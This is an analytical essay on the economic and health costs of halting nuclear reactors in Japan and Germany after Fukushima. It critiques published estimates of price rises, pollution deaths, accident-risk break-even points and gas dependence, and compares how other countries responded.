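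Customers paid for much of this through their bills. Between fiscal 2010 and 2014 the average price of electricity rose by 25% for households and 38% for industry. Household prices rose most in the Tokyo region, also by 38%, as Neidell and colleagues show. They compare January 2011 with December 2014:

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household price |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
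| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Okinawa had no reactors, but its prices still rose by 14%. World fuel prices and the weaker yen would have pushed prices up everywhere, so the halt cannot have caused all of the 38% rise in Tokyo. The increases also don't closely match how much each region relied on nuclear power. Shikoku and Hokuriku relied on reactors a good deal, but their prices rose less because they switched mostly to coal, which was cheap. TEPCO, Tokyo's utility, relied much more on gas.

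An average household of two or more people used 7.7% less electricity in 2014 than in 2010 and paid 13.7% more for it. The poorest fifth of these households spent 4.8% of their budget on electricity and the richest fifth 3.1%, so the increase burdened poorer households more. In late 2014, over half of the companies surveyed by the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry said they could not bear a further increase of 1 yen or more per kilowatt-hour.

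Some of the increase was temporary. According to the EIA, LNG prices fell by 37% and coal prices by 19% in fiscal 2015, and the average retail price of electricity fell by 2%. These declines had little to do with reactors, as only two had restarted by the end of 2015.

### The trade deficit

Japan went from a trade surplus of 5.3 trillion yen in fiscal 2010 to a deficit of 9.1 trillion in fiscal 2014. According to the 2015 white paper, fossil fuel imports account for only about 7 trillion of this 14.4 trillion yen reversal, though people who favour restarts often blame the reversal on the halt. The rest involved other goods, such as machinery and electronics, and can hardly be due to idle reactors.

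Most of the 7 trillion yen was due to a higher yen price for each unit of fuel, not to a greater quantity. Japan's total supply of fossil fuel was only 2.4% higher in fiscal 2014 than in fiscal 2010. Power companies burned much more, but drivers, factories and households used less oil, which offset most of the increase.

The weak yen caused a large part of this increase. A dollar cost about 86 yen in fiscal 2010 and about 110 in fiscal 2014. Oil and gas are priced in dollars, so the same cargo cost almost 30% more in yen even if its dollar price stayed the same. Oil prices mattered more in the earlier years. They rose above $100 a barrel after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when the yen was still strong, and fell sharply from the second half of 2014. Oil prices would therefore account for a much larger share of the increase in fiscal 2012, and the yen for a larger share in fiscal 2014.

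The halt was still expensive. With its reactors running, Japan could have bought less fuel at those high prices, and METI estimated the saving at 3.1 trillion yen a year. That is less than half of the rise in the fuel bill and a little over a fifth of the total change in the trade balance. The trade statistics show the change from earlier years, while METI's estimate compares what Japan spent on fuel with what it would have spent had the reactors kept running.

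### Self-sufficiency, and the fuel shocks of 2022 and 2026

The share of Japan's energy produced domestically fell from 20.2% in fiscal 2010 to 6.3% in fiscal 2014, then rose to 16.4% by fiscal 2024, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *10 questions for understanding the current energy situation* (2026).

These percentages count nuclear power as domestic, although Japan imports its uranium. The agency's release for fiscal 2014 also gives figures that count nuclear power as imported, and by that measure self-sufficiency was 8.2% before the accident and 8.5% afterwards. There is still a good practical reason to distinguish uranium from imported LNG, which is that a utility has much longer to find another supplier if its uranium deliveries stop. A reactor runs for about 13 months on the fuel already inside it, while Japan's LNG stocks cover roughly three weeks of demand,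 according to the energy news service Argus Media.

Japan's dependence on gas became more expensive when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Japan's LNG bill rose by 98% in yen that year, although the country imported 3% less, according to IEEFA's *Japan's diversified LNG procurement strategy cannot fully shield it* (2026). In dollars, the bill rose by 65%. So the dollar price per tonne rose by about 70%, and the weaker yen raised the price in yen by a further 20%. The research group ORF Middle East puts Japan's trade deficit for 2022 at over 20 trillion yen.

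The next shock came in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Japan gets more than 90% of its crude oil from the Middle East. In May it imported 57% less crude than a year earlier and paid 67% more per unit, according to News On Japan's *May Trade Deficit Returns as Crude Oil Import Costs Hit Record High*. The trade deficit for April to September was 2.81 trillion yen (Associated Press' *Japan records a trade deficit as oil imports soar* (2026)). The half-year deficit in 2022 was far larger, although Fortune's headline calls this one a record.

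Japan's energy supplies stayed more stable than prices. Cahill (2026), in *How Japan is managing the energy shock*, writes that Japan got through the first four months of the shock "with relative ease" because it had large oil stocks and a varied set of LNG suppliers, though at a heavy cost. But in October, the government concluded in its annual energy white paper that the crisis measures Japan had built up since the 1970s were no longer adequate (Xinhua, *Japan's energy vulnerabilities exposed by Mideast crisis*, 2026).

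More reactors would have helped with only part of this. Petrol and naphtha, which is used to make plastics, were the products most at risk in 2026, and reactors cannot replace either. Only about 11% of Japan's LNG came from the Gulf region in 2024, but the price Japan pays for LNG generally follows the price of crude oil a few months later, so an oil shock still raises electricity bills. Before the summer, utilities were planning increases that would add about 15,000 yen a year to a household's bill.

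METI estimates that a one-gigawatt reactor saves 850,000 tonnes of LNG a year. Operators in Japan have applied for safety reviews of eight reactors that have not restarted. If each had a capacity of about one gigawatt, running them all would save 6.8 million tonnes a year, around a tenth of the 66 million that Japan imported in 2024. That would help, but Japan would still buy most of its gas at market prices.

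### Deaths from higher electricity prices

Neidell and colleagues argue that the halt also caused deaths. In their account, shutting down the reactors made electricity more expensive, so people heated their homes less, and more of them died in very cold weather. Air conditioners are the main source of heating in most of Japan, so using less electricity in winter often means a colder home.

The economists collected hourly temperatures and monthly data on deaths, electricity prices and household spending for Japan's 21 largest cities, which contain 28% of the population, from 2007 to 2014. Each region had a single power company, which needed METI's permission to change its household prices and had to justify the change by its costs. As a result, prices jumped at different times and by different amounts in different regions, for reasons that had little to do with demand, which gave the economists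 something close to an experiment.

By one estimate, a 10% price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of about two months, probably because people don't notice a price until the bill arrives. The response was clearer in winter than in summer.

Next, they estimated how temperature affects deaths. They sorted every hour into one of eight temperature bands and compared months that had unusually many cold hours with other months in the same city. Each hour below freezing, instead of at 15–19°C, raised the monthly death rate by 0.028%, so a full day below freezing raised it by about 0.7%. Hot hours had no clear effect, presumably because over 90% of homes in these cities had air conditioning.

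The last step combined the two. In simplified form, the equation is

log(death rate) = Σ αᵢTᵢ + δ log(price) + Σ λᵢTᵢ log(price) + controls,

where Tᵢ is the number of hours in temperature band i. The coefficient λᵢ measures whether an hour in that band is deadlier when electricity is more expensive. The controls remove differences between cities in each year, seasonal patterns in each city, and anything that affected all the cities in the same month, such as a national recession.

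A 10% higher electricity price added about 0.01% to the death rate for each hour below freezing, around a third of the basic effect of the cold. This increase was statistically significant, but the effect of price was not significant in any other temperature band. The extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which is consistent with how cold thickens the blood and narrows the blood vessels, particularly in old people.

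From these estimates, the researchers calculated that cold caused 1,683 deaths a year in the 21 cities, 320 of them because of higher prices. Over the four years from 2011 to 2014, higher prices therefore caused 1,280 deaths. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so scaling up to the whole country gives over 4,500.

The causal chain is plausible and the pattern fits it, but both totals are less certain than they look. The calculation uses the whole increase in prices, including the part that would have happened without the halt. Subtracting Okinawa's 14-point increase from those in Tokyo, Hokkaido and Kansai leaves between a half and two-thirds of each. By this rough correction, the halt caused perhaps 650 to 800 of the 1,280 deaths. The halt's true share may be higher, because Okinawa burned almost nothing but coal and oil, which made its prices unusually exposed to world markets.

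The national figure of 4,500 also assumes that the rest of Japan has the same mix of temperatures as the 21 cities in the data. Mountain towns are colder and much of the southern coast is milder, so the error could go either way. Hokkaido had 2,011 hours a year below freezing, compared with 43 in Tokyo and 31 in Kansai. Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the data, has about a twentieth of the sample's population but roughly three-fifths of its exposure to freezing hours, and many homes there burn kerosene or gas for heat rather than using electricity. The economists still found the effect when they left out the northern cities, so Sapporo alone did not produce it.

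Campaigns to save electricity may also have killed people directly. Neidell and colleagues cite an unpublished study by He and Tanaka that found the campaigns raised deaths in hot weather. If so, the voluntary savings that got Japan through its summers did more harm than the household surveys suggest.

### Did the halt kill more people than the accident?

Neidell and colleagues conclude that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. They first compare their totals with a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They later add deaths from the evacuation, since some old and sick people die when they are rushed out of hospitals and homes. The evacuation had caused an estimated 1,232 deaths by March 2015.

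| Cause | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Radiation (projected total) | 130 |
| Evacuation, to March 2015 | 1,232 |
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities, 2011–2014 | 1,280 |
| Higher electricity prices, all Japan, 2011–2014 | over 4,500 |

Deaths from radiation and evacuation together total 1,362, slightly more than the deaths in the 21 cities, so the conclusion depends on the national extrapolation. It probably still holds, because even half of the national estimate of 4,500 is well above 1,362, but the margin is much smaller than in the comparison with the 130 radiation deaths alone. Both totals also kept growing. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun counted 1,368 evacuation-related deaths by March 2016, and electricity prices stayed at least 10% above their old level for years.

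Even an accurate comparison would not show whether the halt was a mistake, because the halt could not have saved the people who died in the accident and the evacuation. A halt can only prevent future accidents, so its benefit is the chance that one of the idle reactors would have had an accident, multiplied by the harm it would have caused.

If the estimate of 4,500 deaths is right, higher prices caused about 1,100 deaths a year. For the halt to save lives on balance, the chance of another accident as deadly as Fukushima would have had to be over 80% a year. Japan had run reactors for about 40 years and had one accident on that scale, which suggests a chance of 2–3% a year. At 2.5% a year, an accident would have had to kill about 45,000 people to justify the halt, or a little over 20,000 if the halt caused only half of the estimated deaths.

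On deaths alone, keeping the whole fleet shut for years looks hard to defend. But deaths leave out much of what people feared. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and many could not return for years. Neidell and colleagues say that the low radiation toll at Fukushima does not guarantee a low toll in the next accident. Nobody in 2011 could put much trust in a figure of 2–3% either, because the regulator had let Fukushima Daiichi run behind seawalls far too low for the tsunami and might have misjudged other sites too.

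That last point supports a short halt much better than a long one. Regulators could learn a lot in the first year or two by checking each site for faults, flood risk and weak equipment, but the extra fuel spending and deaths recurred every winter. Regulators could also have let the safest reactors run while they checked the others, which would have kept most of the protection for much less money.

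Some of the deaths were avoidable even with every reactor off. Japan had enough electricity to heat people's homes, but some people cut back on heating because of the price. The government could have paid part of the winter bills of old and poor households out of general taxation. This would not have made the imported gas cheaper, but fewer people would have died of the cold.

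## What Germany's phase-out cost, and the dispute over whether it was worth it

Germany had enough other power plants to close its reactors without rationing electricity, so the dispute over the cost is mostly about what those plants burned. Critics say extra coal smoke killed thousands of people. Defenders say the closures removed the risk of a catastrophe and sped up the building of wind and solar farms. The best-known estimate of the cost was $12 billion a year, but the same economists later lowered it to between 3 and 8 billion euros.

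### How the economists made their estimate

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, compares how German power plants ran up to 2017 with how they would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Simply comparing the years before and after March 2011 would mislead, because much else changed. Coal became cheaper between 2011 and 2015 while gas became more expensive, so coal plants would have taken share from gas plants even with every reactor running. Germany also more than doubled its renewable capacity, from 52 gigawatts in 2010 to 112 in 2017.

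The economists therefore trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would produce each hour, using inputs that included the demand left over after wind and solar power, the plant's running cost, the weather, and the amount of capacity available elsewhere at lower cost. They treated each border crossing as another plant, with positive output when Germany imported electricity and negative output when it exported.

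They then ran the model twice, once with the real figures and once with the closed reactors added back at about 80% of their capacity. If the other plants had to supply 50 gigawatts in a given hour, for example, 7 gigawatts of extra nuclear power would have reduced that to 43, and the model predicts which plants would have produced less. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the phase-out.

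When the economists tested the model on data they had not used to train it, it explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% in their yearly output. Yearly output matters more for a study of pollution, so the model seems good enough for this purpose. But hourly data for individual plants exist only from 2015, so the predictions for 2011 to 2014 assume that plants behaved then as they did later. The method also gives no standard errors.

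A cruder comparison of the twelve months before the first closures with the twelve months after gave similar results. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatts, hard coal plants added 2 to 3, and gas plants added about 2 on average and up to 6 when demand was very high.

### What replaced the reactors, and how many people died

Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, a doctoral thesis, extended the joint work to the end of 2019. It gives these average changes due to the phase-out:

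| Source | Change in terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −56.4 |
| Hard coal | +17.1 |
| Wind and solar | +15.0 |
| Net imports | +14.0 |
| Lignite | +6.4 |
| Gas | +6.4 |
| Oil | +1.8 |

The replacements add up to about 4 terawatt-hours more than the loss, a sign of how rough the modelling is. Germany still exported more electricity than it imported, so "net imports" here mostly means that it exported less. The figure for wind and solar is an assumption. After Fukushima, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity, and Jarvis assumed that the country would otherwise have built that much less wind and solar.

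To estimate deaths, the economists multiplied each plant's extra output by its reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. They took their figures for the harm from these emissions mainly from a study of Europe's largest coal plants by Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns against coal and has an interest in high numbers. In the thesis, this method gives about 700 extra deaths a year. German coal plants caused about 7,000 deaths a year in total, so nine-tenths of them would have happened even if the reactors had kept running.

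The economists also estimated the harm using readings from air pollution monitors near the plants, and got a figure roughly half as large. In the working paper, this second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population, so it probably missed many deaths further away. Neither method counts deaths outside Germany, even though smoke crosses borders and some of the replacement power came from plants abroad. The true number could well be a few hundred above or below 700.

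The harm from halting a technology people already rely on depends heavily on what they use instead. If Germany had replaced its reactors mostly with gas, far fewer people would have died, but the country would have needed more Russian gas.

### Why $12 billion became 3 to 8 billion euros

People still quote the working paper's estimate that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the journal version of that paper, puts the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. Jarvis had already lowered the central estimate to 3 billion in a thesis written between the two versions.

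| Yearly cost | Working paper, billions of dollars | Thesis, billions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 | not counted |
| Producing and importing electricity | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Saving on accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 12.2 | 3.0 |

The working paper's total converts to about 10.4 billion euros, so the estimate fell by about 7.4 billion. About 4.6 billion of the drop comes from putting a lower money value on each death. Economists call this the "value of a statistical life" and derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 25.60 euros to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay 2.56 million euros to prevent one expected death. The thesis used that value, while the working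 paper used $7.9 million, or about 6.7 million euros.

Leaving out climate damage removed another 1.5 billion. The argument for leaving it out is that the European Union caps total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and factories, and companies trade permits under the cap. If German coal plants use more permits, others in Europe must emit less, so total emissions stay the same. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because governments set the cap and might have chosen a lower one if German emissions had been lower.

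Most of the rest comes from a lower estimate of deaths, 700 a year instead of 1,100. The working paper's main estimate assumed that Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms without the phase-out, so coal had to replace more of the lost nuclear power. Hard coal output rose by 28.5 terawatt-hours a year in that estimate, compared with 17.1 in the thesis. The thesis also assumed that existing reactors cost 30 euros per megawatt-hour to keep running, while the working paper counted only 10, mainly for fuel. The higher figure lowered the estimated cost of closing them, but the thesis also added the cost of the extra wind and solar farms.

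So the lower total mostly reflects a different choice of how to price a death, and only partly new evidence about Germany. Both prices have serious defenders. Under other assumptions, Jarvis's estimates range from 1.4 to 8.7 billion euros, depending most on the value assigned to a life. Without a price on lives, the comparison is between 1,100 deaths and 700. The thesis's conclusion still gives $12 billion and 1,100 deaths, figures apparently left over from the earlier draft.

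### Electricity prices

The phase-out had little effect on prices in the 2010s. The thesis finds that it raised the wholesale price by 1.2 euros per megawatt-hour, about 3%. Matthes (2012), in *Exit economics*, had expected the increase to peak at 5 euros or less for a few years, and argued that market participants had been preparing for the closures since 2002. That forecast was quite accurate, at least until the gas crisis.

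Keppler, in *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated a larger price rise of 7 euros and put the direct cost of the phase-out at 58 billion euros. That figure doesn't include deaths. It seems to be the 75.8 billion that replacement electricity would cost, plus the 12.6 billion that consumers lose through higher prices, minus the 30.2 billion needed to run the reactors for longer. This assumes running costs of only 12 euros per megawatt-hour. At the 30 euros in Jarvis's thesis, the total would be about 26 billion. Some of the money consumers lose also goes to the companies that sell the electricity.

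The four utilities that owned the reactors also owned many lignite and hard coal plants. According to the working paper, the phase-out raised yearly profits by about $0.4 billion at lignite plants and $0.3 billion at hard coal plants. The utilities' share of these gains offset part of their losses on the reactors, and they later received compensation as well.

### How likely an accident would have to be

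Closing reactors pays off if it prevents enough accident damage. If closure costs *C* a year and one major accident would cost *D*, the yearly probability of an accident at which closure breaks even is

*p* = *C* / *D*.

The working paper does the same calculation for the whole period in which the phase-out reduces nuclear output. It puts that period at 21 years, assuming that the reactors would otherwise have run ten years longer. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out costs about $250 billion. The paper takes the damage from Fukushima as $330 billion to $750 billion, a range from the Japan Center for Economic Research. Dividing $250 billion by $750 billion gives a break-even probability of one in three over the 21 years. Using the thesis's lower cost, 63 billion euros divided by 640 billion euros gives one in ten.

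The table instead gives the yearly probability for the lowest and highest published costs. The last row assumes an accident ten times as costly as the highest figure for Fukushima.

| Damage from one accident | Closure costs 3 billion euros a year | Closure costs 8 billion euros a year |
|---|---|---|
| 280 billion euros | 1.1% (1 in 93) | 2.9% (1 in 35) |
| 640 billion euros | 0.47% (1 in 213) | 1.25% (1 in 80) |
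| 6,400 billion euros | 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | 0.13% (1 in 800) |

A loss of 6,400 billion euros is more than Germany's economy produces in a year. The figure is extreme, but a German accident could cost much more than Fukushima did. The wind carried most of Fukushima's radioactive material out over the Pacific, whereas Biblis is on the Rhine, within about 60 kilometres of Frankfurt.

Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette that the world's reactors have an even chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or about 0.5% to 1.2% a year. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors in 2011. If they were as risky as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany would have been between 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 2,200 a year. The closures up to 2019 removed only about 40% of the German fleet's output, so they would have avoided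 a risk of between 1 in 13,400 and 1 in 5,400 a year.

With the highest estimate of Fukushima's damage and the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, closure is worth its cost only if the accident risk is at least 1 in 213, which is at least 25 times the risk given above. If an accident were ten times as expensive, the required risk would still be at least twice that figure. Closure is therefore worth its cost only if one assumes both an enormous accident and unusually dangerous reactors.

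The second assumption has some basis, since Germany closed its oldest plants first, including the four without proven protection against a small aircraft crash. If those plants carried nearly all the risk of the German fleet, closing them would roughly break even in the last row of the table at the lower cost. This supports closing the oldest reactors in 2011 much more than closing the newest in 2023.

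At 640 billion euros per accident, Germany's phase-out avoided an expected loss of at most about 120 million euros a year, and it cost 3 billion. People sensibly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, but this was an expensive premium. Deaths from air pollution account for more than half of the 3 billion. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) suggests why people accept such a trade. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, yet the much rarer plane and train crashes cause more emotion, and deaths from coal smoke are even more scattered than deaths on the road.

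### The case for the phase-out

The environment ministry and the Greens defend the phase-out on several grounds besides the risk of accidents. One is that reactors produce waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and Germany still has no permanent place to put it. Closing the reactors early kept this problem from growing but did not solve it, because the waste from about fifty years of operation still needs a repository.

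Studies usually put the combined cost of waste and accident risk at 1 to 4 euros per megawatt-hour. Jarvis also tried 30 euros, which raises the benefit of the phase-out from 0.2 to about 2 billion euros a year. In the central case, this leaves a net cost of a little over 1 billion euros a year. So someone who thinks experts have underestimated these risks tenfold should find the phase-out much less wasteful than its critics do.

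The argument that war makes reactors dangerous has grown stronger since Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. Accident statistics cannot measure the risk of a deliberate attack. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that did 640 billion euros of damage, removing that risk would be worth 640 million euros a year, several times the benefit from avoiding ordinary accidents. Nobody knows the real probability. Closing the plants also removes only part of the danger, because spent fuel stays at the sites for decades, though it becomes less hazardous as it cools.

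Defenders also say that the reactors held back renewables. The technical argument, that reactors run constantly and crowd the grid when it is windy, is not very convincing, because German reactors could vary their output to some extent. The political argument is more convincing. Because the reactors were due to close, ministers had to find replacements, and voters who disliked nuclear power had a reason to pay for them. German consumers paid 26 billion euros for renewables in 2017 alone, and they might have refused if the reactors had been due to run into the 2030s.

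Critics reply that Germany could have built the same wind farms and closed coal plants instead. Whether they are right depends on how much of the building the phase-out caused, which nobody can measure directly. Jarvis tested a case in which it led to 60 terawatt-hours of extra wind and solar power by 2020, twice the central assumption. In that case, the extra power nearly replaces the lost nuclear output by 2020 and there is little extra pollution, but the new plants cost so much that the total bill stays about the same. A country can apparently close reactors without causing more deaths from pollution if it pays for clean replacements early enough.

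Some defences of the phase-out are weaker. RenewEconomy's *Why Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* cites Italy as a large industrial economy that has never used nuclear power, but Italy had reactors, gave them up after Chernobyl, and has long relied on imported electricity.

Germany's coal-fired generation fell from about 260 terawatt-hours in 2010 to little more than 100 in 2024, by which time the last reactors had closed. Giving up nuclear power therefore did not require Germany to burn more coal permanently. The phase-out may still have done harm, because coal use could have fallen sooner with the reactors running.

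### WePlanet's figure of 24,000 deaths

The largest estimates come from WePlanet, an environmental campaign network that supports nuclear power. It published *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) with the Anthropocene Institute. The report estimates that the exit had caused over 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026. It puts the cost of the emissions at 74 billion euros, or about 1,800 euros per household.

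They subtract Germany's actual nuclear output in each year after 2010 from its 2010 output of 133 terawatt-hours, and add up the differences to get a total loss of 1,086 terawatt-hours. They assume that until 2023 coal replaced 98% of the loss and gas the other 2%. They then multiply each fuel's share by its death rate from a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, which is 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 2.8 for gas.

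WePlanet's estimate of deaths is higher than Jarvis's because it includes much more coal power, not because it uses an old death rate for coal. Jarvis's estimate of 700 deaths a year from 23.5 terawatt-hours of extra coal power works out to about 30 deaths per terawatt-hour, slightly above the rate WePlanet uses. For the years up to 2019, WePlanet's method gives about 10,500 deaths, while Jarvis's 700 a year gives about 6,200.

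The 98% figure comes from *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that uses hourly data and shares two authors with the report. The figure doesn't allow for imports or for wind and solar farms that Germany built because of the phase-out, which together make up nearly half of the replacement electricity in Jarvis's thesis.

WePlanet's assumption that all the reactors would have kept running at their 2010 level until March 2026 matters just as much. The 2002 law would have closed the last one by about 2023, and even under the 2010 extension, most of the seven oldest, which together made up about a third of total capacity, would have closed around 2020. Yet 38% of the lost electricity WePlanet counts falls in 2023 or later. The assumption is fair for measuring the loss from giving up nuclear power altogether, but poor for measuring what Angela Merkel's government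 changed in 2011.

WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* reported a loss of about 800 terawatt-hours up to 2023, and the total has grown by a fixed 133 terawatt-hours for each full year since. Germany's coal plants generated less than that in 2024, so the extra nuclear power could not have replaced only coal. WePlanet allows for this by assigning gas a larger share of the replacement power. Its emission figures imply that gas replaced about 42% of the lost output in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

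The 74 billion euros is the least reliable of the headline numbers. It comes from pricing every tonne since 2011 at 78 euros, the price of a permit in September 2025, although permits cost less than 10 euros for much of the 2010s. Governments sell most of the permits that power companies need, so a large part of the money is public revenue rather than a loss to the country.

Applying Jarvis's rate of about 12 deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power to the years before 2023 gives around 8,400 deaths. This estimate is rough but probably closer to the effect of the closures than 24,000 is. It is still higher than the 4,000 Chernobyl deaths that WePlanet uses for comparison, though that figure covers only the most exposed people and other estimates are several times higher.

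### Russian gas and the crisis of 2022

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also blame the phase-out for making Germany more dependent on Russian gas, but their own calculation hardly supports this. If gas replaced only 2% of the lost output until 2023, it generated about 16 terawatt-hours of extra electricity over thirteen years.

Jarvis's estimate is higher, at 6.4 terawatt-hours a year, and the working paper's is 8.3. A gas plant turns roughly half of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so generating that much would take 13 to 17 terawatt-hours of gas a year. Germany was using around 900 to 1,000, mostly for heating and industry, so the phase-out added less than 2% to its gas use. The country depended on Russian gas mainly because of its boilers and factories, which reactors could not have supplied without a long and expensive conversion to electricity.

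The effect was larger in 2022. Three reactors had closed on 31 December 2021, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and nuclear output fell from 65 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 33 in 2022. If gas plants had made up the whole difference, they would have needed about 65 terawatt-hours of gas, around 7% of national use. Keeping the reactors open would have saved a useful amount of gas in a year when the government was asking people to turn down their heating, but it would have replaced only a small part of the Russian supply, which had been about half of Germany's gas.

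The last three reactors ran throughout 2022, so that year's very high electricity prices already reflect their output. The working paper found that losing 53 terawatt-hours a year raised the wholesale price by 3.9%. In proportion, losing these reactors' 33 terawatt-hours would have raised it by roughly 2.4%, or about 5 euros at 200 euros per megawatt-hour, a common price in 2022. The real effect would probably have been larger, because the plants that would have replaced their output were burning extremely expensive gas. Even if it had been four times as large, most of the price rise would have happened with or without the reactors.

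Replacing the electricity would still have been expensive. Generating 33 terawatt-hours in existing reactors costs about 1 billion euros at 30 euros per megawatt-hour, while buying the same amount at 200 euros per megawatt-hour costs 6.6 billion. With prices that high, closing three reactors would have cost more than 5 billion euros a year, several times the yearly production cost of the whole phase-out in the 2010s. The government avoided this by keeping the reactors open until April 2023. Prices had fallen far by then, but at 100 euros per megawatt-hour the loss would still be about 2.3 billion euros a year.

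### The gas price rise of 2026

The attack on Iran in February 2026 made gas more expensive again, and this time Germany had no reactors left. It had replaced much of its Russian gas with liquefied gas, imported directly or through its neighbours, so it was competing with Japan and other Asian buyers for the same cargoes.

The most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the wholesale price of electricity for every seller, and that plant often burns gas. If gas rises by 10 euros per megawatt-hour, a plant that converts half of the gas's energy into electricity needs 20 euros more per megawatt-hour of electricity to break even. When that plant sets the price, every other seller also receives the extra 20 euros. Germany's last three reactors had a combined capacity of about 4 gigawatts, while the country's demand can exceed 70 gigawatts. If they had kept running, gas plants would still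 have set the price in most of the same hours.

Had the reactors stayed open, their owners would have earned an extra 20 euros on each megawatt-hour, or about 660 million euros a year, while customers' bills would have fallen only a little. The government could have taxed that windfall to lower bills, as it briefly did with other power plants after the 2022 crisis. Without the reactors, more of the higher fuel cost goes to suppliers abroad.

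## Political conditions that made the shutdowns possible

After Fukushima, most countries with nuclear power reviewed the safety of their reactors and kept them running. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), safety requirements generally rose around the world, but governments made very different decisions about nuclear power itself. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, count 13 permanent reactor closures worldwide in 2011, most of them in Germany, when about 430 reactors were operating. Japan and Germany were exceptions, so any explanation of their shutdowns also has to account for why other countries kept their reactors on.

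The table compares seven countries. The nuclear shares for the first four are Hoffman and Durlak's figures for 2010. The British share is for 2009 and comes from *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013).

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity | Response to the accident | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | No general order, but reactors stayed off after inspections | 15 reactors restarted by October 2026 |
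| Germany | 23% | Closed eight reactors and set dates for the other nine | Last three closed in April 2023 |
| United States | 20% | Reviewed safety and went on extending licences | Still has the world's largest fleet |
| France | 74% | Reviewed safety and reinforced its plants | Still got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 21% | Reviewed safety and kept its plans for new reactors | Now building new reactors |
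| Switzerland | over a third | Ruled out new reactors but let the old ones run | Closed one reactor in 2019; in 2025 the government proposed lifting the ban on new ones |
| Italy | none | Voters rejected a plan to build reactors | Still has none; in 2025 the government proposed allowing them again |

Only Japan and Germany halted reactors that people were relying on. Italy had closed its last reactor in 1990, and more than 90% of those voting in a 2011 referendum rejected a plan to build four new ones. China suspended approvals for new reactors within days of the earthquake but kept its 13 existing ones running during inspections.

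### The American, French and British reviews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force within days of the accident and gave it 90 days to report. On 21 March 2011, ten days after the earthquake, the NRC gave Vermont Yankee, a reactor in service since 1972, a 20-year licence extension. It was one of 23 American reactors with the same General Electric design as the damaged ones, according to Physics Today's *Safety reviews, not shutdowns, are ordered in the wake of Fukushima* (2011). The NRC could presumably have waited for its own task force, but its executive director told senators he saw no reason to slow down. A congressman introduced a bill to suspend licensing until new safety rules were in place, but it did not become law.

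The task force made 12 main recommendations in July and concluded that the reactors could safely keep running in the meantime. Hoffman and Durlak criticise the task force for treating the accident as an earthquake followed by a giant wave, which few American plants would face. The task force itself had found that many plants lacked a clear guide for managing a severe accident and relied on outdated data. An engineer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Senate that 93% of American reactors had batteries that would last only four hours in a blackout. American officials could have drawn a much more alarming conclusion from this evidence, but it was also reasonable to think that plants could fix these faults while running.

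Vermont Yankee closed at the end of 2014 anyway, mainly because cheap gas had made its electricity uncompetitive.

The French regulator required plants to add a "hardened safety core", essential systems strong enough to survive hazards beyond those the plant was designed for. In 2015 parliament voted to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50% by 2025. Hoffman and Durlak found little sign that worries about Fukushima motivated the vote, and the government presented the cut as a way to diversify supply. France closed two old reactors in 2020 and dropped the target in 2023.

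In Britain, the chief nuclear inspector found "no reason for curtailing" the operation of any plant. In a poll that summer, 36% of people supported building new reactors and 28% opposed it.

Skea and colleagues rate Japan, Germany and Britain on ten conditions that might explain their decisions. They call the ratings their "subjective view". Six of them are:

| Condition | Japan | Germany | Britain |
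|---|---|---|---|
| Need for energy security | High | Medium | Low |
| Grid connected to other countries | Low | High | Low |
| Independence of the regulator | Low | High | High |
| Public sensitivity to nuclear accidents and weapons | High | High | Low |
| Strength of the anti-nuclear movement | Low | High | Medium |
| Belief that alternatives are available | Low | High | Low |

Energy security needs alone explain little about countries' nuclear policies. Of Britain, Germany and Japan, Britain had the least need of nuclear power for energy security, yet it was the only one firmly committed to building more.

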